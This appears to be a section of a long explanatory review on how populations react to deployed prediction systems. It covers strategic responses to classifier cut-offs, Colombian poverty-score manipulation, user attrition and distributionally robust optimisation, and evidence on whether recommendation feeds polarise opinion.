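Conger and colleagues also tested a classifier that was never retrained. They fixed x at 2.2, although 1.5 would have minimised the initial error, and let the population respond. The fixed classifier started with a higher loss than the retrained one but ended with a lower one, and the strategic group did worse. This makes sense because gradient descent fits the classifier to people as they are now and ignores how they will react to the change. A fixed, stricter cut-off can deter some of the movement that retraining only responds to afterwards. So an operator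 who stops retraining to reduce its error won't necessarily benefit the applicants.

### The convergence theorems don't cover the split

Conger and colleagues prove that the process converges when aims compete, in the two extreme cases where one side responds instantly. Both theorems require

$$\alpha\tilde\lambda > \Lambda_1$$

Here $\tilde\lambda$ measures how tightly the reference distribution holds people together. For a normal curve, it is 1 divided by the variance. Λ₁ is an upper limit on the curvature of the gain f₁, and it equals b²/4 for the logistic classifier. The condition therefore requires the penalty for moving to outweigh the pull of the classifier.

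The same condition rules out a second peak. This is a deduction from the paper's equations. Without peer influence, the logarithm of the settled density is log $\tilde\rho$ + f₁/α plus a constant. The first term's second derivative is at most −$\tilde\lambda$, and the second term's is at most Λ₁/α. If α$\tilde\lambda$ is greater than Λ₁, their sum is negative everywhere, so the log-density always curves downwards and can have only one peak. Peer influence of the kind the theorems allow doesn't change this, because it enters with a minus sign and the theorems assume that W curves upwards.

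In the exact case, α$\tilde\lambda$ is 1 and Λ₁ is 2.25, so the condition fails. If b varies and the cut-off stays midway between the clusters, the model gives two equal normal curves whose centres are b standard deviations apart. Together they form two peaks only if b is greater than 2, or equivalently if b²/4 is greater than 1. In the main simulations, with α = 0.1, the condition would hold only if the reference distribution had a standard deviation below about 0.21. The argument doesn't depend on that number, because any two-peaked final state shows that the condition fails.

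So the theorems guarantee convergence only to one-peaked populations, and they don't cover the paper's best-known result. The simulation can still be correct, because the condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and with a fixed classifier the formula above still gives a single final distribution. But the theorems can't support a claim that retraining leads to polarisation, since they identify circumstances in which it doesn't.

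The split also depends on conflict between people and the classifier. If people want the classifier to label them correctly, f₁ becomes a quantity they try to minimise, and its sign changes. Under the paper's assumptions, the log-density then curves downwards for any positive α, so the settled population has one peak however easy it is to move.

### Later models

Conger and colleagues (2024) test what happens when an operator relies on the mean. One leading method changes the classifier slightly at random, records the population's average after each change, and fits a straight line to predict how the average will respond. In their simulation, this method left x at about 0 throughout, while ordinary gradient descent raised x and achieved a lower loss. The mean-based method detected a shift in the average but not the second peak, so it underestimated the effect of the people who had broken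 away. Conger and colleagues calculate that their convergence condition does not hold in this run, which is consistent with the deduction above, but they report that the process converged anyway.

Another experiment in the 2024 paper added peer influence to real loan data. A thousand simulated applicants who didn't qualify could change two of their eleven features, age and the number of times they had been at least 90 days late with a payment. Age is an odd choice because applicants can only lie about it. Under one assumption, applicants moved away from one another, while under the other, near neighbours repelled each other but distant applicants attracted each other, which produced swarms. The classifier's overall accuracy was about the same in both cases. But of the unqualified applicants it had wrongly approved at the start, the classifier ended up labelling 20% correctly in the first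 case and 9% in the second.

*Monotone Multispecies Flows* (Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the convergence theory to any number of interacting groups and to games in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Its example is a simulated market in which two service providers compete for users from two strategic populations.

*Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (He, Bolognani and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism, using a simulation of a political party that keeps adjusting its position to please 1,000 voters. Voters who lean towards the party's position move closer to it, and voters who lean against it move further away. Voters face no penalty for changing, so the split comes from people reacting in opposite directions.

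They compared three ways of updating the party's position. The first polls voters at every step and moves towards their current average. The second does this only at every fifth step. The third also estimates how voters will respond and takes this into account. When voters' initial opinions had little lasting influence, only the second method produced two peaks in the final distribution of agreement with the party. The third came closest to the best achievable level of support.

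The first method didn't produce two peaks even though it didn't anticipate people's reactions, so anticipation wasn't needed to prevent polarisation. The difference between the first two methods was how often they updated. A plausible explanation is that holding a position for five steps gives voters on the far side time to move away before the party can win them back. In Conger and colleagues' model, by contrast, the speed of updating changed how the population evolved but not where it ended up. Random shocks in that model let anyone change sides eventually, whereas He and colleagues' voters receive no such shocks, so the side they start on can decide where they finish. Whether slow retraining causes a lasting split may therefore depend on how easily people can change sides later.

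### A real cut-off in Colombia

All of these splits are simulated. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines a real scoring rule, a poverty index that Colombia used to decide who could receive social benefits, chiefly subsidised health insurance. Interviewers visited households and recorded their housing, education, income and family details, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified at 47 or below. The data cover about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

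Municipal officials received the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998 the density of scores dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew in later years. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed a smooth distribution. Camacho and Conover checked whether officials had become better at finding poor families, but the balance of interviews between poorer and richer neighbourhoods had stayed roughly constant.

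The evidence points mainly to officials rather than families. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with half of the people in a national survey. Most of them (91%) were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded about 45,000 interviews in a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that politicians used eligibility to win votes.

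This supports part of the theory. A known cut-off changed the distribution of scores, and the timing matches the release of the formula. But the number of scores fell sharply at the threshold, without forming two clusters with a trough between them. The altered scores were concentrated between 35 and 47, where many genuine scores already lay, so they added to an existing cluster.

The case is also evidence against the assumption that people respond only if they are close enough to the threshold. That assumption holds when each extra point takes more effort. But an official filling in a form can enter a very low score almost as easily as a score just under the threshold, and the 45,000 people with a score of 31 were 16 points below it. In Camacho and Conover's model of the politician, a fixed share of ineligible people therefore receive lower scores, however far above the threshold they start.

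Conger and colleagues later fitted their model to these data. They held the threshold at 47, assumed that half the population was strategic and gave that half an initial normal distribution centred on 54. The model reproduced the cliff, but they had chosen its gain and cost terms so that its final state would match the distribution observed in 1998. The fit shows that a gradient flow can describe bunching at a cut-off, but it doesn't test whether the model could have predicted the bunching.

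## How can average accuracy rise while a small group disappears?

In the splits described so far, people's scores changed but everyone stayed in the population. People can also stop using a system that serves them badly. The operator's average error may then fall only because the people with the largest errors have left.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which two groups use a system that makes the same prediction for everybody. The correct value is 1 for everyone in group A, which has 70% of the users, and 0 for everyone in group B, which has 30%. The operator minimises the average squared error, so it predicts the population mean, 0.7. The squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 for group A and 0.7² = 0.49 for group B. After each round, group A's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the two errors,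 and the operator refits the model to the users who remain.

| Round | Share of group A | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average error | Average error at the original 70/30 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.192 | 0.212 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.045 | 0.621 | 0.167 | 0.218 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.024 | 0.715 | 0.131 | 0.231 |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.078 | 0.256 |
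| 5 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.299 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 (if anyone returned) | 0 | 0.300 |

The average error falls from 0.21 to 0 in six rounds, and so does the population's variance, which equals the average error in this example. An operator who watched these two numbers would see steady improvement, while the error for anyone still in group B doubled. The whole improvement comes from a change in who is counted. If we keep counting the two groups at their original shares, the average error rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

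Jin and colleagues call this polarisation. They measure *participation disparity*, the gap between different groups' shares of a system's users, and here it grows from 0.4 to 1. This differs from a two-peaked split, since the population starts with two clusters and ends with one.

### Why an equal split may not last

The idea goes back to Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They use the term *disparity amplification* for a gap in accuracy that widens because badly served users leave and take their data with them, as in the voice-assistant example earlier. Their *retention dynamics* describe how many users a group has from one round to the next:

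$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the expected number of users in group k and $R_k$ is the group's average error under the current model. The function ν gives the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the error rises, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers in each round.

Even two groups with equal sizes and equal errors may not stay equal. Suppose the correct values are −1 and 1, and the fraction of users who stay is $e^{-\text{error}}$. With equal groups, the best prediction is 0, both errors are 1, about 37% of users stay, and newcomers replace the rest. If, by chance, the group at 1 gains 1% more users and the other group has 1% fewer, the prediction moves to 0.01. This lowers the larger group's error to 0.98 and raises the smaller group's to 1.02. One round later, the larger group's surplus is 1.1%, and it keeps growing.

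Hashimoto and colleagues give a general test for this. A split between groups is unstable if a small change in group sizes alters the groups' errors more strongly than the retention process can offset. Here the strength of the effect is 4 and the limit is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable and the model drifts towards serving only one group.

Newcomers pull the shares back towards equality. If the fraction of users who stay each round were $e^{-1.5\times\text{error}}$, only 22% would remain, and a 1% surplus would shrink to 0.9%. In this model, a system whose users tend to stay can therefore be more likely to lose a group than one with high turnover.

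If the operator instead minimises the average absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the groups differ in size. In that case, no retention function makes the equal split stable.

A group can be driven out even when it isn't a minority. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender with two kinds of user, those who like popular items and those who like niche ones. The niche users leave when the share of users who like popular items exceeds a threshold, which was 35% in the main simulation. Niche users therefore left even when they made up half of the user base, but stayed when they made up three-quarters. The threshold depends on how easily one model can tell the two kinds of user apart, and if it can do so well enough, both groups stay whatever their sizes.

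The threshold also moves as people come and go. In one run, both groups visited more often at first, so an operator would have had no reason to worry. But the threshold fell from 53% to 49%, below the popular users' share of 50%, and the niche users then left.

### Do badly served people leave?

These models all assume that larger errors make people leave. Hashimoto and colleagues tested this with a text autocomplete system. They trained language models on 366,361 tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English. They built ten systems, using two training methods at each of five shares of African-American English, from 10% to 90%. They recruited 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects using one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would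 keep using the system.

The researchers used these answers to estimate satisfaction and retention at every mix of dialects, then simulated how the user base would change. Ordinary training gave the minority a median satisfaction of 3.7 and a retention rate of 0.7. With the alternative method described below, these rose to 4.0 and 0.85, while the majority's figures fell slightly.

The experiment measured real people's reactions to real predictions, but workers only stated an intention about a short task, and nobody left. The researchers also assigned them a dialect, so the "minority users" were people copying tweets in African-American English, whatever their own speech. Workers' comments suggest they particularly liked the system's slang completions, which the training objective didn't take into account.

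Shashidhar and colleagues analysed about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, counting users as having left if they went 30 days without any activity. Close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Users who left also tended to click on items further down the recommendation list, as one would expect if the system had ranked items badly for them. But niche listeners may differ from other people in ways that affect how long they stay on any platform, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of poor recommendations.

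Other evidence goes against the assumption that people leave a service that treats them worse. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) followed up drivers on an online platform and found that minority drivers were more likely than others to keep using it. Among new drivers, it found no evidence that minorities left more often. People may stay with a service that treats them worse if they have no better alternative. In that case the group and its higher error remain in the data, so the average is less misleading.

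Departures can also mislead analysts when they have little to do with group membership. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political discussion on Reddit, 70.5% of users appeared in only one period. Those who remained were the most active users, whatever their views. What looked like growing polarisation came from this turnover rather than from people changing their opinions.

### Training for the people with the largest errors

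The alternative method in the autocomplete experiment was *distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO. Ordinary training gives every person's error the same weight. DRO asks how bad the average error could become if someone were allowed to change the weights, within a limit, and picks the model for which this worst case is least bad:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le r}\ E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)]$$

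P is the current data, Q is a reweighted version of it, and ℓ is the error on one person. The distance D is the *chi-square divergence*, which is the average of (w − 1)² over P, where w is the factor by which Q multiplies a person's weight. The radius r limits how far the weights can move.

In the 70/30 example, DRO with a radius of 0.2 predicts 0.5. Any other prediction would have a worst-case average error above 0.25, because the worst reweighting shifts weight towards group B if the prediction is higher and towards group A if it is lower. At 0.5, both groups have an error of exactly 0.25, so neither has more reason to leave and the shares stay at 70% and 30%. However, the average error also stays at 0.25, whereas without DRO it would start at 0.21 and later fall to zero.

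DRO can protect a group without a record of who is in it, because any group corresponds to a reweighting of the data. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the reweighting multiplies its members' weights by 10 and everyone else's by 0. If that reweighting is within the radius, the group's average error can't exceed the worst-case average, so a model that keeps the worst case low also keeps the group's error low. This is useful for services such as speech recognition, which rarely have data on their users' demographics.

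Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a radius of (1/α − 1)² is large enough to cover a group with share α. For a 10% group this gives 81, but 9 is enough. Reweighting to that group raises a tenth of the weights by 9 and lowers the rest by 1, so its distance is 0.1 × 9² + 0.9 × 1² = 9. A larger radius makes the method guard against more extreme reweightings. A radius of 9 lets the worst case put all the weight on a tenth of the population, while a radius of 81 allows the same for the worst-served 1.2%, who may have nothing in common except large errors.

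To implement DRO, Hashimoto and colleagues set a threshold η, ignore every error below it, and minimise the average squared amount by which the other errors exceed it. In a simulated classification task that began with two equal groups of 1,000, ordinary training usually became unstable, and the minority's accuracy dropped quickly after about 300 rounds. DRO kept it at about 80%. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy under DRO was 75%.

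The method has drawbacks besides the higher average error. Large errors may come from a neglected group, but they may also come from mislabelled records or from someone feeding the system false data. *Contextures* (2025) reports that outliers made DRO training unstable and its results poor, and that removing 1,000 high-error examples from a dataset greatly affected two DRO methods. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) argues that the worst case covers many changes in the data unrelated to demographic groups, so the bound may reveal little about the groups people care about. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their approach unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the people it protects may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

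### Will retraining settle?

Jin and colleagues also object that a fairness method that works on fixed data may stop repeated retraining from settling once the population reacts to the model. One common method penalises differences between the groups' errors. This penalty can destroy the convexity (the single-bowl shape of the error function) that the convergence theorems rely on, and in their simulation the model did not settle.

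Their example against DRO is less convincing. Two groups have the values 1 and −1, and each group grows when the prediction moves towards it. In their calculation, the prediction swings between 0.2 and −0.2 forever. But they first find the worst weights for the previous model, then fit the new model to those weights. DRO as defined above chooses the model and the weights together. In this example it predicts 0, which gives both groups the same error, and the population settles at an even split. The swing is a danger for an operator who takes this two-step shortcut, but the example doesn't show that DRO itself fails. Still, nobody has proved that repeated DRO settles in general.

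Jin and colleagues propose three replacements that preserve convexity. The simplest adds each group's squared error to the objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_s p_s R_s(\theta) + \rho\sum_s p_s R_s(\theta)^2$$

where $p_s$ is the group's share and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring gives extra weight to the group with the larger error. A second version squares each individual's error and so needs no group labels, and a third adjusts the groups' weights according to their errors in the previous round.

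Retraining with any of these converges if the population doesn't respond too strongly to the model. The response has to be weaker when the penalty is stronger, so an operator who pushes harder for equal errors can be less sure that retraining will converge.

The 70/30 example doesn't meet this condition even without a penalty, because the condition guarantees exactly one stable outcome and the example has three: group A alone, group B alone, and an even split. The squared penalty doesn't stop group B from shrinking, however large ρ is. The best prediction stays above 0.5 as long as group A is larger, so group B always has the larger error. Even in the limit of an infinitely strong penalty, group B disappears after 13 rounds instead of six, whereas DRO would have kept it at 30%.

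The experiments are more favourable. Jin and colleagues tested the three methods on synthetic data, credit records grouped by borrowers' age, and images of handwritten digits grouped into 0–4 and 5–9. In each case, ordinary retraining led to the largest gaps in error and participation, and stronger penalties reduced them. The digit experiments used a neural network, which the theory doesn't cover, and some runs were unstable. All the departures were simulated, and the retention formula set a minimum for each group's share, such as 2% in the synthetic data and 10% for the digits. Because no group could vanish, the experiments show that the methods narrow a gap but not that they prevent a group from disappearing.

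### Stable for the people who remain

Two papers from 2026 show that an operator can reach stability without the sensitivity condition that earlier convergence theorems required. That condition often fails when decisions depend on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of Wisconsin schools, where a student's chance of graduating jumps if the predicted chance falls just below the level that triggers extra help. With jumps like this, there may be no performatively stable model. For example, if everyone's value is 1 when the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 when it is higher, a retrained model's prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

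Farina and Perdomo get round this by letting the operator choose at random among several models. They use algorithms with *no regret*, meaning that over many rounds the average error is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Gradient descent is one example, given a convex error function. They prove that if the operator picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has deployed, the mixture is performatively stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced, up to an error that shrinks with time. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond. The no-regret property limits how much better any other model could have done on the data that arrived, and the random differences between those data and the underlying populations cancel out on average.

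A version of the theorem covers populations that depend on every model deployed so far, as they do when people join and leave. A second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), shows how to reduce the number of models the operator has to try, from a power of the desired precision to roughly its logarithm. It also shows that, under a slightly stricter definition of stability, the operator can get a single stable model by averaging the parameters of such a mixture if people respond weakly enough.

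Farina and Perdomo write that common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, by which they mean an operator that never stops changing its model. Their claim is compatible with the warning from Jin and colleagues. In the 70/30 example, the operator stops changing its model, but only after group B has gone. From the sixth round on, the prediction is 1 and the error is zero, so no other prediction could do better on the data the operator receives, which no longer include the people who left.

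In this example the fairer model, which always predicts 0.5, would keep both groups at their original shares. But it isn't performatively stable in the ordinary sense, because an operator facing a 70/30 population could reduce its average error by switching to 0.7. Choosing the model with the lowest error on the population it eventually creates wouldn't help either. An operator who predicted 1 from the start would drive group B out in three rounds and have no errors afterwards. Farina and Perdomo also cite earlier work with examples in which the stable model has the highest possible error on the population it produces.

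Accuracy can also improve while people become worse off, even when nobody leaves. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender whose decisions change applicants' later chances of repaying. Suppose a borrower has a 50% chance of repaying, so the lender has a 50% chance of being wrong whether it approves or refuses the loan. If the lender approves and the borrower repays, that chance of repaying stays at 50%. If the borrower defaults, it drops to 10%, and the lender can refuse the next application with only a 10% risk of being wrong. On average, approving the first loan lowers both the lender's expected error on the next application and the borrower's chance of repaying from 50% to 30%.

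Valdrighi and colleagues also found cases where the lender's and applicants' interests coincide. If repaying a loan makes people better borrowers, a lender that approves slightly more applicants from the disadvantaged group may have lower costs later than one that ignores fairness. In simulations based on US credit scores, policies that gave fairness little weight ended up worse for both sides than some fairer policy, provided the lender counted only the results of loans it had made. A trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the original data may therefore disappear after deployment.

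The result depends heavily on which kind of fairness the operator aims for. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) modelled a lender that had to satisfy equality of opportunity, a criterion that compares the lender's decisions across groups. The lender met the criterion early and then behaved like one that sought only profit. Between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender instead had to equalise outcomes such as wealth, it served nearly everyone and kept two-thirds of the maximum profit.

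## Do recommendation systems polarise opinion, and would a survey show it?

A recommendation system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person, usually by predicting what that person will click on or watch. Critics have long worried that these systems increasingly show people what they already agree with, until the population splits into two camps. A pollster would normally look for this split by surveying a new sample of people every few months. Such polls can detect two camps forming, but they can miss large changes in individuals' opinions.

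### Opinions can move while their distribution stays still

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, model a person's next opinion as a weighted sum of their initial opinion, their current opinion and the latest recommendation:

$$x_{k+1} = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_k + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_k$$

Here $x_0$ is the initial opinion, $x_k$ is the opinion at step k and $u_k$ is the recommendation. The weights α and β are the same for everyone. A larger α keeps opinions closer to their initial values.

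The system receives only a reward, such as clicks, and not the person's opinion itself. The reward is higher when the recommendation is closer to that opinion. The system starts with a random recommendation and then repeats whichever past one earned the highest reward, except that it tries a new random one at regular intervals.

The model is easiest to solve if each person keeps receiving their first recommendation. Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.7, which leaves a weight of 0.2 for the recommendation. Someone who starts at 1 and always receives −1 moves to 0.6, then 0.32, then 0.12, and eventually settles at −0.33. With these weights, the final opinion is always one-third initial opinion and two-thirds recommendation, because α/(1 − β) = 1/3.

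Now suppose that initial opinions and recommendations are independent, and that both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person moves two-thirds of the way from their initial opinion to their recommendation, so the variance of the final opinions is (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9 and the standard deviation is 0.75. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between the initial and final distributions of opinion is 0.25, but the root-mean-square distance that individuals move is 0.94, almost four times as far.

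The two figures differ because the Wasserstein distance matches people by rank, whereas people in the model change rank. About 35% of them finish on the opposite side of the average from where they began.

A survey would still detect a change here, because the standard deviation of opinions shrinks by a quarter. If the recommendations were slightly more varied, with a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1, the variance of the final opinions would be 1/9 + (4/9) × 2 = 1. The population would then end with exactly the distribution it started with, and a survey would detect no change. Lanzetti and colleagues describe another way to get this result, in which α shrinks towards zero and people keep no attachment to their initial opinions.

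| | Recommendations as varied as opinions | More varied recommendations | No attachment to initial opinions (α → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of recommendations | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Final standard deviation of opinions | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Movement of the population ($W_2$) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical movement of a person | 0.94 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| Share of people who change sides | 35% | 39% | 50% |

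In the last two columns, the mean, the variance and every quantile are the same before and after, so looking at the whole distribution, which solved the problems in the earlier examples, doesn't help. Repeated surveys of different people show only the distribution at each date, so they can't settle whether the system changed anyone's mind. Interviewing the same people each time, in a *panel* survey, would show whether individuals changed their opinions. In the second column, the correlation between people's first and last opinions would be only 1/3. Some of that change could come from careless answers or from events in the news, so the researchers would also need a comparison group that didn't receive the recommendations.

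The solved case is extreme because the recommendations are random. If each person received only content that exactly matched their initial opinion, nobody's opinion would change. Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated systems that search for better matches, trying something new every 1 to 21 steps. When α was small, the settings that changed individuals most tended to change the population least. This pattern weakened as α grew.

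### What turns one camp into two

In this model, polarised content doesn't always polarise the people who see it. In one simulation, the distribution of recommendations had two peaks, at −1 and 1, and the system tried a new recommendation every three steps. Opinions ended up close to a normal curve because each person saw content from both sides and averaged it. If the system had kept showing each person their first recommendation, the distribution of opinions would have had two peaks as well.

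*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. The model represents tastes and content as directions, and a user likes a creator's content if the angle between them is less than 90°. Suppose two users are 20° apart, one at 80° from a creator and the other at 100°. If the system keeps showing both of them that creator, the first user moves to 0° and the second to 180°, so they end up with opposite tastes.

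Creators in the model also adapt, moving towards users who like their content and away from those who don't. Lin and colleagues prove that if the system has some chance of recommending every creator to every user, and creators adapt slowly enough, everyone eventually gathers near one position or two opposite ones. From almost any starting point, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such a state. Each step in that sequence has a positive probability, so the sequence will occur sooner or later, and everyone then stays in that state.

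The paper describes this as guaranteed polarisation, but its definition of polarisation includes the case where everyone agrees. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often two camps form. Lin and colleagues also leave open how long the process takes.

Adding a few random recommendations, a common way to increase variety, can work against platforms that try to prevent filter bubbles. It ensures that every creator can reach every user, and by the theorem this leads to at most two clusters. If the system instead recommends only the k most relevant creators to each user, more clusters can survive. With 50 creators and k = 5, some states with ten clusters last forever. Restricting recommendations in this way reduced polarisation in simulations with artificial data and with film ratings.

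The two models predict different effects from exposure to varied content because they make different assumptions about how people respond to content they dislike. Lanzetti and colleagues never give a recommendation a negative weight, so people always move towards what they see. In both cases they solved, normally distributed opinions and recommendations produce another normal distribution. Lin and colleagues make the weight negative for disliked content, so people move away from it and small initial differences can grow into opposite positions. The voters in He and colleagues' simulation split for the same reason.

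Evidence is mixed on which assumption fits real people. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) cites one large field experiment in which more content from the opposing party reduced polarisation and another in which it increased polarisation.

Two camps can also form without any personalisation. *Population polarization dynamics and next-generation social media algorithms* (Johnson, Manrique and colleagues, 2017) models people who compete for something that only about half of them can get. Each time news arrives, they decide whether to act on it or do the opposite, and they change strategy after repeated failures. If the reward for success is at least as large as the penalty for failure, strategies gather at the two extremes. This happens whether everyone sees the same news or separate groups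 see different news. A strategy in a competition is only loosely comparable to a political opinion, but the model is a reason not to attribute every two-peaked survey result to a recommender.

### Experiments on real feeds

Most field experiments measure *affective polarisation*, or hostility towards the opposing party. This differs from a split into two camps, since people can agree on policy and still dislike each other. Researchers often measure it with a *feeling thermometer*, on which people rate a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

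Academics ran the best-known early experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, working with Meta, which owns both. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave consenting users a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter-bubble theory more directly by demoting posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Other teams limited reshared posts or removed political advertisements. None of the four changes had a detectable average effect on polarisation.

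A newer experiment suggests a reason why switching an algorithm off may do so little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The assignment switched the algorithm on for some users, switched it off for others, and left the rest with the feed they already had.

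Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of policy and current affairs. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed affective polarisation.

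The algorithm showed people more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Users who later turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so their feeds may not return to what they were. Gauthier and colleagues note that the two groups of users may also have differed in unmeasured ways. But an experiment that only removes an algorithm can fail to detect the effects it had when people first used it.

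Piccardi and colleagues instead changed which posts appeared near the top of X's algorithmic feed. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, including three days without any change, and 1,256 people completed it. For 727 participants, the researchers compared an unchanged feed with one that demoted these posts. The demotion made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party. For the other 529, they compared an unchanged feed with one that contained more of these posts, and the additional posts made people 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals came close to zero. *Science* published a later version in 2025.

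*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments. It ran for six months around the 2024 US election and covered 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. The researchers compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved constructive posts up, another also moved toxic posts down, and a third added news from reliable sources. The last two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or would appeal to both parties.

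Together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they rated their own party lower. Moving toxic posts down and adding news had the largest effects, at 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The alternatives had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

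All these results are average differences between groups. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) does report a distribution, but of attention rather than opinion. In its model, a chronological feed reduces users' average engagement but spreads engagement more evenly across the prominent accounts they already follow.

The experiments are also limited because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because journalists, politicians and other creators would adapt what they post. Judging by Lin and colleagues' model, such adaptation could also work against the platform's aims.

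### What an average effect of zero leaves open

Average affective polarisation rises if Democrats and Republicans both grow colder towards each other, but it can miss a change in which some people grow colder and others grow warmer.

Suppose people's ratings of the opposing party have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and a new feed makes half of the ratings 5 degrees warmer and half 5 degrees colder. The average effect is zero, and if the direction of the change is unrelated to people's initial ratings, the standard deviation rises only to 25.5. An experiment would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual 5% significance level.

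Surveying the same people twice makes the effect much easier to detect. If the change in a person's rating between surveys has a standard deviation of 10 degrees in the control group, the feed would raise it to 11.2 in the treated group, and about 630 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. The experiments on X and the one by Stray and colleagues surveyed people before and after, so their data allow this comparison. The comparison can show that effects varied, but not exactly how many people the feed made more hostile.

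The feed might instead make the coldest half colder and the warmest half warmer. The average would still not change, but the standard deviation would rise from 25 to about 29. About 330 people per group would be enough to detect that rise, even without comparing individuals. An average effect of zero doesn't rule out this kind of polarisation, but a researcher with an ordinary-sized experiment could check for it by also reporting the standard deviation.

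Comparing subgroups is a partial substitute. Piccardi and colleagues looked for differences by party and several other characteristics chosen in advance, and found none that were significant. But each comparison is between two averages, so it cannot reveal differences among people of the same party, and the experiment was small for detecting differences between subgroups.

Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample was also too small to compare subgroups reliably. Still, the change in policy views seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. If so, the algorithm pushed one side of the political spectrum away from the other, making people's policy views more spread out even though their feelings about the parties did not change.

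### People who see the most extreme content

Averages are also a poor guide when a few people receive most of the exposure. In a 2024 review in *Nature*, Ceren Budak and co-authors argued that most people see little false or inflammatory content and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe who tend to seek it out. They recommended holding platforms responsible for what happens in this fringe. Stray and colleagues cite several studies that found that exposure to misleading or untrustworthy content is rare. Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of YouTube's algorithm and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles. These findings are reassuring about typical users but don't rule out serious effects on a few.

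Exposure to hostile posts was uneven in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. Their extension demoted an average of 85 such posts per user per day, but the median was 22. If the counts were lognormal, as such quantities often are, the top tenth of users would account for about 64% of the demoted posts and the top hundredth for about 25%. Exposure could be even more uneven among all users of X, because the researchers recruited only people whose feeds contained some politics.

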